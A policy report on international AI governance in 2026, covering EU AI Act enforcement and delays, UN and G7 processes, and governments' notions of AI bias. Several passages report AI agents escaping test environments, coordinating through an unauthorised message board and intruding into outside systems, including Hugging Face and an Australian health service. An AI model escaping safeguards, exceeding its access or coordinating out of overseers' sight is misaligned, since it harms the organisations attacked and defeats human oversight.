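For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone under these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in Europe and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The investigations would concern AI agents that got out of test environments and broke into other systems.

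These investigations may expose a gap in the law. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the companies' tests. If they are right, the strongest law on frontier AI does not cover the stage at which these agents escaped. The Commission could reply that a company's handling of its internal tests shows whether it manages the risks of the models it sells. Any gap could spread beyond Europe, because other governments may copy the law.

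The EU contributes to a wider agreement mainly through its market. A developer that tests a model to sell it to some 450 million Europeans usually sells the same model elsewhere, so people in countries such as Australia and Kenya also benefit from the EU's law. But other governments have no right to see the reports that the developer sends to Brussels. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a model that could interpret images. The EU also cannot force the American government to make commitments, even though it can regulate American companies that sell in Europe.

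### The delay to the high-risk rules

The EU was retreating from other parts of the AI Act while its powers over frontier models were growing. The Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps the police. These rules include duties on data quality, human oversight and bias, and most of them were due to take effect in August 2026.

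In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The following spring, the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on fixed dates of December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. The Commission also wanted to simplify the rules, for instance by letting more medium-sized companies use the lighter paperwork already available to small ones.

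The Commission's official reason for the delay was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and several member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies could have faced fines for failing to meet requirements that had not been fully explained. This is a good argument for a delay, though the EU was partly responsible for the problem.

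The other reason was competition. Many European companies complained about the cost of the law, and governments worried about falling further behind the United States and China. France and Germany jointly asked for a twelve-month delay at a summit in Berlin in November 2025. The Trump administration had attacked European technology rules all year, and critics accused the Commission of giving in to it. But European industry and governments wanted the delay for their own reasons, so it probably would have happened without American pressure.

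The EU's retreat appears to concern fairness more than AI safety. The delayed rules cover particular uses of software that is often quite simple, and they mainly protect people against unfair or careless decisions. The safety duties for the most capable models took effect on time. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission even sought more power for its AI Office, which supervises those models.

The delay could still affect later negotiations. A government considering a binding commitment will have seen the EU move a legal deadline that was less than a year away, and a company that dislikes the frontier rules has learned that lobbying can work. European leaders also still want speed as well as safety. Less than a month after hosting the Paris meeting, Macron called for faster investment so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe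 to accelerate AI investment* (2026). The Paris signatories had allowed for this aim by asking for rules that are "clear, understandable, and predictable" and linking legal certainty to companies' growth.

### The G7 at Evian

France chaired the G7 in 2026 and hosted its summit in Evian in June. The Paris signatories say their effort built on earlier ones, including the "G7 Evian AI meeting". The G7 works by consensus, so the United States could block any joint text on AI in Evian. In Paris, willing governments and companies could sign without the United States.

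The G7's members then split over the two texts. Canada signed both, Germany signed only the Call, and France, Japan and Britain signed only the Paris Declaration. Italy and the United States are on neither launch list. These rich democracies have discussed AI together since the Hiroshima process began, yet they could not all support even a voluntary text on frontier safety. Britain will find consensus harder to reach at the G20, where China and Russia also have to agree.

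### Did the breaches of 2026 change governments' minds?

During 2026, leading developers disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. The leaders who signed the Call gave this as a reason for acting, writing in the preamble that capable AI systems have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They also mention warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

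The warnings seem to have mattered at least as much to Støre. Five days before the launch, he said governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced they were losing control of what they made, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He was commenting on the latest developments in AI, a week after Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger publicly warned about their speed. By then Støre was in close contact with leaders abroad. His message at the launch was that the world must get better control, according to the headline of Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (2026).

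Ten of the 20 countries that launched the Call, including Norway and Finland, had not signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The British government chose whom to invite, however, so their absence doesn't show that they were unconcerned at the time. The other ten, including Germany, Canada and Singapore, had signed it and so recognised the risk of catastrophic harm three years before the Call. The breaches probably made this existing worry more urgent for them.

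There is less reason to think the breaches changed Britain's or France's position. Britain refused to sign one Paris text in 2025 and signed another in 2026, but only the second was about severe risks, and Britain had changed prime minister in between. France had shown less concern about frontier risks when it hosted the 2025 summit. By November 2026 Macron was warning of "real risks to our collective security", which suggests a change, though he did not attribute it to a particular incident.

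Three weeks after the launch, Norway's government was still working on its AI safety strategy, even though researchers were warning of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. In *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*, Urke (2026) reported concerns in the Norwegian debate that it is hard to know how much to regulate a technology and that Norway might fall even further behind.

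## What have governments agreed at the United Nations?

Governments have agreed at the United Nations to study AI together and to discuss it every year, but not to limit what anyone may build. Since 2024 the General Assembly has adopted broad principles, created a scientific panel and started an annual dialogue. Lower-income countries have mostly used these talks to ask for computing power, skills, data and a say in the rules. The Security Council discussed the danger of losing control of AI in September 2026, at a meeting meant for speeches, not decisions.

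### Two resolutions and a compact

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on March 21, 2024. The United States led the drafting of the text, which mainly concerns how AI systems should behave. In it, governments ask one another to "refrain from or cease" using systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law, and they encourage developers to look for risks before release. On July 1 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, led by China, on access to the technology. It calls for help for countries that lack AI capacity and for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, wording that fits China's complaints about American export controls.

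Each power joined the consensus on the other's resolution. They gave up little by doing so, since both resolutions exclude military AI and neither is binding.

The Assembly can adopt a text by consensus even when some members object to it, as long as nobody asks for a vote. On September 22, 2024, Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future, an agreement on reforming international cooperation, just before its adoption. African states moved to set the amendment aside, and their motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the pact without a vote.

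The Pact for the Future has an annex called the Global Digital Compact, which covers internet access, data and online rights as well as AI. In the compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. They negotiated the details later, which took most of a year.

### How consensus shaped the Panel and the Dialogue

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, starting from the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which collected governments' ideas in February. The table compares that paper with two UN drafts, one from June (UN, 2025) and one dated July 17 (UN, 2025), and with the resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted on August 26, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

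| Subject | February paper | June and July drafts | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future dangers | The Panel would do "horizon scanning" and offer "early warnings" | Neither appears | Neither appears |
| What should come out of the talks | "Non-binding outputs" | June: a chapter in a wider UN review; July: negotiations on a declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |
| Help for developing countries | Capacity-building programmes | June: "capacity gaps"; July: high-performance computing, skills and open models as well | As in July |
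| Choosing the experts | Open nominations and a selection committee | June: due consideration for governments' nominees; July: no mention of them | Due consideration again; at most two experts of one nationality or affiliation |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule on disclosure | June: disclosure encouraged; July: disclosure required | Disclosure required |

The losses that matter most for AI safety are the panel's duty to warn of dangers it saw coming and the declaration. A declaration would have given governments a text to honour, whereas "common understandings" could turn out to be a list of topics.

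Other changes made the Panel stronger. The conflict-of-interest rule became compulsory, which helps because many leading experts have ties to AI companies. Under the nationality limit, Americans and Chinese can together hold at most four of the 40 seats. Neither country can therefore dominate the Panel, but the limit also leaves less room for people who have worked on frontier models.

The drafts don't identify who asked for each change. According to the UN's account of the adoption, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not abandoned its core priorities, such as capacity-building.

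The Assembly could have adopted the resolution by majority, without consensus. But its resolutions on AI are only recommendations, so they depend on goodwill, and a panel that studies frontier AI has good reason to want American support. For a while the compromise seemed to have worked. The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote, though it asked for one that same morning on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

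### What the two bodies may do

The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They may summarise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, publish one main report a year, and add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel could report that a common safety test fails to detect deception, but it could not tell governments to make developers use a better one. Its mandate does not allow it to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's test results.

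The Panel doesn't need governments' permission to publish. Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, so a single objection can hold up a sentence, but the AI resolution contains no such step. The Panel's co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year.

Briefs have also made up slightly for the negotiators' decision to drop early warnings from the Panel's work. As the General Assembly opened in September 2026, the Panel published an account of July's attack on Hugging Face, including the unauthorised message board through which OpenAI's agents had coordinated, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The account came about two months after the attack, too late to be an early warning, but it gave governments without their own AI experts a description of the incident that didn't come from the company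 responsible.

The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, where governments, companies, academics and campaigners discuss AI governance. It can't adopt rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary that no government has to endorse. The resolution limits both bodies to civilian AI and calls for the UN to support them "within existing resources", plus voluntary donations.

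### The vote on the Panel's members

The United States acquiesced for less than six months. On February 12, 2026, it called for a vote on the Panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its European allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The Panel already existed by then, so the vote could not undo it. According to the UN's record of the meeting, the American representative also objected to the Dialogue and asked the UN to return to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The concessions of 2025 had therefore persuaded the United States to stay silent on the mandate, but had not won its lasting support.

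The governments in favour wanted different things from the Panel. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran wanted it to listen to developing countries. Britain's representative urged the experts to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Ukraine's objection to the Russian nominee arose partly because the final resolution had restored a role for governments' nominations.

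### Geneva, July 2026

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* adds that they included more than 60 ministers. A three-minute speech from each delegation would have taken over eight hours in total, so there was little time for bargaining.

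There, the Panel presented a preliminary report that its members had finished in three months. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global mechanism to ensure AI benefits everyone, and said any future agreement must put safety first, especially for children (Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026).

The co-chairs published their summary on September 8. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the four points on which they saw governments converging:

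- AI has great promise for development, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and children's protection in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these mentions loss of control or help with weapons. The point on human rights also suggests more agreement than there was. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compared governments' statements and found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 did not mention human rights at all. Uruguay also delivered the Group of 77's statement, so a country can evidently hold a view of its own and leave it out when it speaks for a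 divided bloc.

The scholars also found very little in the statements about where governments should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. They thought access to technology was the subject most likely to produce commitments. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that universal participation gives the UN its claim to legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum.

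### What lower-income countries ask for

The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, usually speaks together with China. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered in Geneva, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group's members range from very poor states to rich ones such as Singapore, but their requests overlap.

Computing power comes up most often, because training or even running a large model takes chips and electricity that many countries cannot afford. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that governance also meant "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South", where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. The G77 wants technology transfer and new sources of finance to close this gap, although it accepts that the finance would be voluntary.

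On skills, the group wants help to go beyond "isolated training activities" and strengthen universities, research centres and regulators. The UN already does a lot in this area, but not very coherently. A UNESCO official told the Dialogue that 66 UN bodies were running 623 AI initiatives, only 87 of which involved more than one body, according to the transcript of the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* session. She added that tools and research far outnumbered training.

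Developers train AI models on data that is mostly in English and a few other major languages, so the models tend to do worse in languages with less written material online. When South Africa chaired the G20 in 2025, it secured support for an "AI for Africa" initiative that included representative datasets as well as computing power and training. The South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, also raised the issue of data ownership. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warned that developing countries could come to depend on foreign AI, including systems "trained on their own national data".

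Lastly, they want to take part in the forums where others write the rules. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries belonged to all of them. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. The G77 said in Geneva that the next divide would be over "access to the capacity to shape technology".

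A country can have a formal seat at the Dialogue without having influence. In April 2026 the G77 had to ask for travel support so that developing countries could attend. These countries still contributed to the preparations. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

### Do they want development rather than safety?

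Observers sometimes conclude that lower-income countries care about development and leave safety to richer ones, and the G77's Geneva statement partly supports this. All four of its proposals for future work concern training, money, partnerships or better coordination within the UN. It recognises the importance of "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI and of human oversight, but only near the end, and it doesn't mention weapons or loss of control.

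But a statement for a bloc as large as the G77 covers what its members agree on, and may leave out things some of them care about a great deal. Five G77 members, Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE, signed the Call for Control. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration in November. At Bletchley Park in 2023, Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda recognised the risk of catastrophic harm from AI. Kenya later became a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes.

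The African Union's 2024 AI strategy makes "minimising risks" one of its five areas of work, alongside building capabilities and attracting investment. In July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa and China, also said that global governance of AI should "mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries".

These examples show that the claim is too sweeping, but not that most developing countries prioritize severe risks. Five G77 members signed the Call at its launch, and well over a hundred did not. Their priorities are understandable, since a health ministry without reliable electricity or trained staff already has a concrete problem, whereas a frontier model that escapes control would probably come from a company in California or China over which the ministry has no authority.

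Some of what developing countries ask for would also make them safer. A country with computing power and trained engineers can test a model before its hospitals use it, and is more likely to notice when an AI agent has entered its networks. But wider access can also conflict with safety. The G77 wants technology transfer, and developing countries gain a lot from open models, but nobody can recall an open model after its release. An agreement that restricted the release of the most dangerous models would be easier for these countries to accept if it also gave them access to safer ones.

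### The Security Council meeting of September 23

France, which held the UN Security Council's presidency that month, called a meeting of ministers on September 23, 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes a session a year earlier in which members raised military misuse and digital inequality, and differed over global and national rules. On the day of the 2026 meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed the OpenAI agent's intrusion into the country's health statistics service.

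Xinhua's account gives the main positions:

- **France** said that AI's capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and called for common rules and a global governance mechanism within the UN framework.
- **Britain** said that governments must ensure safe AI and open companies, and that the great benefits of AI would come only with regulation in place.
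- **The United States** ruled out a pause.
- **China** wanted equal attention to development and security.
- **Russia** wanted human control of AI, under national rules.

France asked for a global mechanism, which makes its absence from the Call for Control, launched two days earlier, more puzzling. It now seems more likely that France stayed out because it wanted to lead its own effort than because it disliked the idea of a new institution. Britain and the United States disagreed most directly, since Britain sees regulation as a condition for enjoying AI's benefits and the United States sees it as the main threat to them.

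The four invited speakers agreed with one another more than the governments did. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), all four asked for better reporting of AI incidents. Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report it. Sam Altman asked for fast, accurate reporting and secure channels for warning governments and the operators of critical infrastructure. Dario Amodei proposed notifying other countries of incidents that matter for global security. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested making companies share the full record of what an agent did, which investigators would want after an attack like the one on his company.

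Unlike the others, Delangue was less worried about powerful AI itself than about its unequal distribution between attackers and defenders, and among companies and countries. He wanted more open-source AI to spread control more widely, and warned against frightening the public with science-fiction imagery. Bengio also listed concentrated power as a threat, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

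Incident reporting was the most practical idea at the meeting, because governments could adopt it without agreeing on a pause, a regulator or a limit on any model. Britain came closest of the five governments to taking it up when it asked for stronger protection against AI accidents. That week the United States and China announced an incident channel that covers only the two of them.

### What 128 speeches can show

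At that month's General Debate, 128 of the 194 speakers raised AI, up from five in 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Speaking time is limited, so this is good evidence that AI had become an ordinary subject of foreign policy.

The count of speeches mentioning AI doesn't show what the speakers wanted done about it. Trump's speech rejecting "globalist" control counts the same as one supporting a global regulator, and a passing reference to AI in farming counts as much as ten minutes on loss of control. To learn how many governments would support a commitment, someone would have to sort the speeches by what each speaker asked for. Even then, some governments might not sign a commitment they had supported in a speech.

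### The next Dialogue

Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. They have a harder job than their predecessors, because the 2025 resolution asks them to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The first co-chairs admitted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of that governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

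Whatever governments agree on will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The United States could ask for another vote then, but it would lose if countries voted as they did in February 2026. The current Panel members' terms run until February 2029.

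## What do governments mean by bias in AI?

Governments use the word "bias" for two problems. Discriminatory bias means systematically worse errors or outcomes for one group of people than for another. Ideological bias is a political or cultural slant in an AI system's output. European law and the main UN text on AI ethics address discriminatory bias. The Trump administration has concentrated on ideological bias, while China both bans discrimination and requires AI services to uphold an official ideology.

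An attempt to fix one kind of bias can look like the other. Suppose a company's image generator draws nearly every chief executive as a white man, because most of the executives in its training pictures were white men. The company then adds a hidden instruction to vary the race and sex of the people it draws. A European regulator might see this as correcting discriminatory bias, while an American official buying software for the government might see it as ideological bias, since the company has changed the output to suit a view of how society should look. If the company removes the instruction, the official will be satisfied, but the original skew will return.

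### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

The text with the widest support is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the 193 members of the UN's agency for education, science and culture adopted in November 2021. It asks everyone who builds or uses AI to make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid reinforcing or perpetuating "discriminatory or biased applications and outcomes", and says that people who suffer discrimination should have an effective remedy. Because the wording covers outcomes, a company could fail to meet it without meaning to discriminate.

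UNESCO also uses "fairness" more broadly, to mean sharing AI's benefits between rich and poor countries, urban and rural areas, and speakers of different languages. Lower-income countries ask for something similar at the UN. The recommendation lists political opinion, along with race, gender and disability, among the characteristics that should not exclude anyone from AI. A government could therefore invoke this list against a system that served conservatives worse than progressives. But the list protects people who use AI or are affected by it, and does not require a chatbot's answers to be neutral.

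The recommendation is voluntary. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, but in July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again at the end of 2026, complaining that the agency promoted "divisive social and cultural causes".

The Council of Europe's AI convention would be binding, and its Article 10 sets out two duties (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party must take measures to ensure that AI activities respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination, "as provided under applicable international and domestic law". This applies existing law to AI and leaves the definition of discrimination largely to that law. Each party must also take measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities", which could mean active steps to help disadvantaged groups. An American official who regards such steps as favouritism would probably object, although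 this duty also depends on a country's existing human rights obligations.

Other parts of the convention come closer to addressing ideological bias. The preamble opposes the use of AI for unlawful censorship, and Article 5 requires governments to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. These passages are mainly about threats to democratic debate, so a government that used AI to silence its critics would violate them, but a model with a mild political slant would not obviously do so.

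The convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. Of its 21 signatories, which include the United States, only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through its own AI Act, so the convention will probably add little for companies in Europe.

### Bias in the EU's AI Act

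The AI Act has the most detailed rules on discriminatory bias. Article 10 covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Developers must examine their data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. For instance, a company that trained hiring software on the records of one mostly male engineering firm would have trouble showing that its data represented applicants in general.

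To find out whether a system treats groups differently, a developer has to know who belongs to which group. European data protection law makes this difficult, because it generally forbids companies to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. For example, a company would need to know applicants' religion to test whether hiring software rejects Muslims more often than others.

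The AI Act therefore contains an exception. The developer of a high-risk system may process sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The developer must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on to others, and must delete them after correcting the bias, if not sooner. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the companies that use them. The EU's data protection authorities asked to keep the strict necessity test.

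These duties will not apply to uses such as hiring until December 2027 because the high-risk rules were delayed. The Act does not require chatbots to be politically neutral.

### The American order on "woke AI"

In his 2023 order on AI, Biden warned that irresponsible use of the technology had caused "new types of harmful discrimination". Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* calls Trump's view "the inverse" because he treats Biden's concern with equity as the problem. When Trump signed his own order on July 23, 2025, he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, "and neither do other countries", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

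The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. The order defines DEI to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often people of each race or sex appear in a model's output, and using concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". The definition also includes "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", which the Council of Europe's convention covers too.

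The order gives three examples without naming the companies. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, in pictures users asked for. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The historical pictures were inaccurate, and the answer about the apocalypse was absurd. The second model's refusal was discrimination, and a European official could object to it for the same reason Trump did.

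The two sides disagree more about the concepts on Trump's list. "Unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" are common explanations of how an institution can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. People who write fairness rules often rely on these explanations when they ask developers to look for unequal outcomes. Under Trump's definition, building them into a model is ideological bias.

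Federal agencies may buy only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** models should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models should be nonpartisan and should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

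The last exception makes the neutrality principle partly a disclosure rule. Under the order, officials must let companies comply by publishing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. A company might therefore sell a slanted model if it disclosed the slant.

The order applies only to models the government buys. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how privately sold models work, but that as a buyer it must avoid models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This is the best argument for the order, because an agency that uses AI to summarise reports or answer citizens' questions has good reason to want accurate and fair answers, whichever party is in power. Still, large companies may not want to maintain separate models for the government and everyone else, so the order could also affect what the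 public gets.

### How agencies apply the order

The White House budget office issued instructions on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies to include both principles in new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. The instructions expire after two years unless the budget office extends them. They do not apply to national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow them there where feasible.

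Companies must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of tests for political bias. A common test uses pairs of prompts. For example, the tester might ask a model for a speech praising a Republican senator and another praising a Democratic one, then check whether it helps equally with both. If a company refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the company the cost of removing the model.

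Vought repeated the neutrality principle but left out the words "such as DEI". This makes the instructions sound more even-handed, and an agency could use them against a right-leaning model. He also suggested that agencies ask about any changes a company had made to comply with rules from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". That would cover the EU's AI Act, Chinese rules and U.S. state laws. The question could make a company wary of applying a European fairness measure to a model that it also sells to federal agencies, though it does not ban such changes.

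Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supported the aim of neutral AI but thought the instructions were too weak to achieve it. Companies may test their own models, and agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Most of the main developers already had contracts. Hickok also complained that users' reports of bad answers usually go to the company, which has a reason to play them down. Vought did require agencies to create their own process for these reports, but not to publish them.

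Hickok's main example was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation had told the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and responses that appeared to question the death toll of the Holocaust. Both are failures of truth-seeking. Yet the government kept expanding its use of Grok, even though Michael Kratsios had told senators that the consequences of selling it an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". When Hickok wrote in March 2026, this looked like selective enforcement, and it gave other governments reason to doubt that the US government's idea of neutrality was impartial.

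### The federal risk framework and state laws

In its AI Action Plan, published the day Trump signed the order, his administration told the Commerce Department to remove all references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from a guide to managing AI's risks. NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, publishes the guide, and companies can choose whether to follow it.

Taken literally, this instruction is fairly narrow. The 2023 guide asks organisations to prioritise "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in the workforce that manages AI risks, and the plan would remove that wording. But the guide also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "fair – with harmful bias managed". A careful editor could remove the workforce passage and keep the advice on testing systems for unfair results, though a less careful one might treat the whole subject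 as DEI.

Two other orders suggest that the administration objects to more than the vocabulary. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against "disparate impact", where a practice harms one group more than another, even without proof of intent. Congress has written this idea into employment law, so the order changed only how the government enforces that law. Most AI systems that discriminate do so unintentionally, so a government that looks only for intent will miss much of the discrimination that the EU's rules are meant to catch.

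The second order, issued the same day as Vought's instructions, concerned state laws on AI. Trump criticised a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", writing that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal treatment or effects. The American government thus presented a law against discriminatory bias as a cause of inaccurate, ideologically driven output.

Trump's concern is sometimes justified. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a developer who forces the predicted rates to match will make some predictions less accurate. But unequal results can also come from bad data, and correcting the data makes a system fairer and more accurate. A law against algorithmic discrimination might lead developers to make either kind of correction, depending on the details.

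### China's content rules

China deals with both kinds of bias in the same article of its 2023 rules on generative AI. Services for the public must uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and equality. They must not produce content that calls for the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Developers must also take effective measures against discrimination based on characteristics such as ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health when they choose training data and design algorithms.

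A 2024 technical standard sets tests for these duties. It lists discriminatory content and content that violates socialist values as separate categories of risk. A model must decline at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. Some questions in the second set concern politics, history and ethnicity, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every question on a sensitive subject.

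Both the Chinese rules and the American order let the government judge which political content is acceptable. But the Chinese rules require a particular set of values, while the order requires neutrality, at least officially. The Chinese rules also reach much further, since they cover any service offered to the Chinese public, and the authorities can suspend a service that breaks them. An American company that fails the neutrality test loses a government contract but can still sell its model to other customers.

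Chinese officials regard the official values as the proper standard and departures from them as harmful, so they do not call their own requirement bias. But answers that satisfy a Chinese regulator can count as ideological bias for the Trump administration, whose Action Plan told the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The department published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025.

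### Why Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, three days after refusing to sign the Paris statement. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would study the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit crimes. It also quoted Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, saying that the institute's work "won't change".

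The announcement did not specify which kind of bias it meant, but Kyle (2025) made this clearer ten days later in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that his department was addressing "bias and discrimination" through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on technical and social remedies. He said the change was made because the new name matched what the public expected of such an institute and because AI's capabilities in areas that affect national security had grown over the previous 18 months. He also warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so the word "security" did not exclude loss of control.

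Critics doubted that the other programmes would be enough. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He thought neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. When Rishi Sunak set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, he promised that it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

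Kyle's claim of continuity is plausible if the institute had been doing little work on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start" had been on security. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen also takes different skills from checking whether it treats job applicants fairly, so separate bodies could reasonably do the two jobs. But a small grant programme is a weak replacement for a permanent institute with access to the most capable models.

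On June 3, 2025, U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) tells the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The center will also look for "malign foreign influence" in rivals' AI systems and guard against what the department considers unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

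Lutnick's announcement does not mention bias or fairness, but the change on those issues had begun earlier. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that a new agreement with the institute's outside researchers dropped references to AI safety and "AI fairness" and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority for them.

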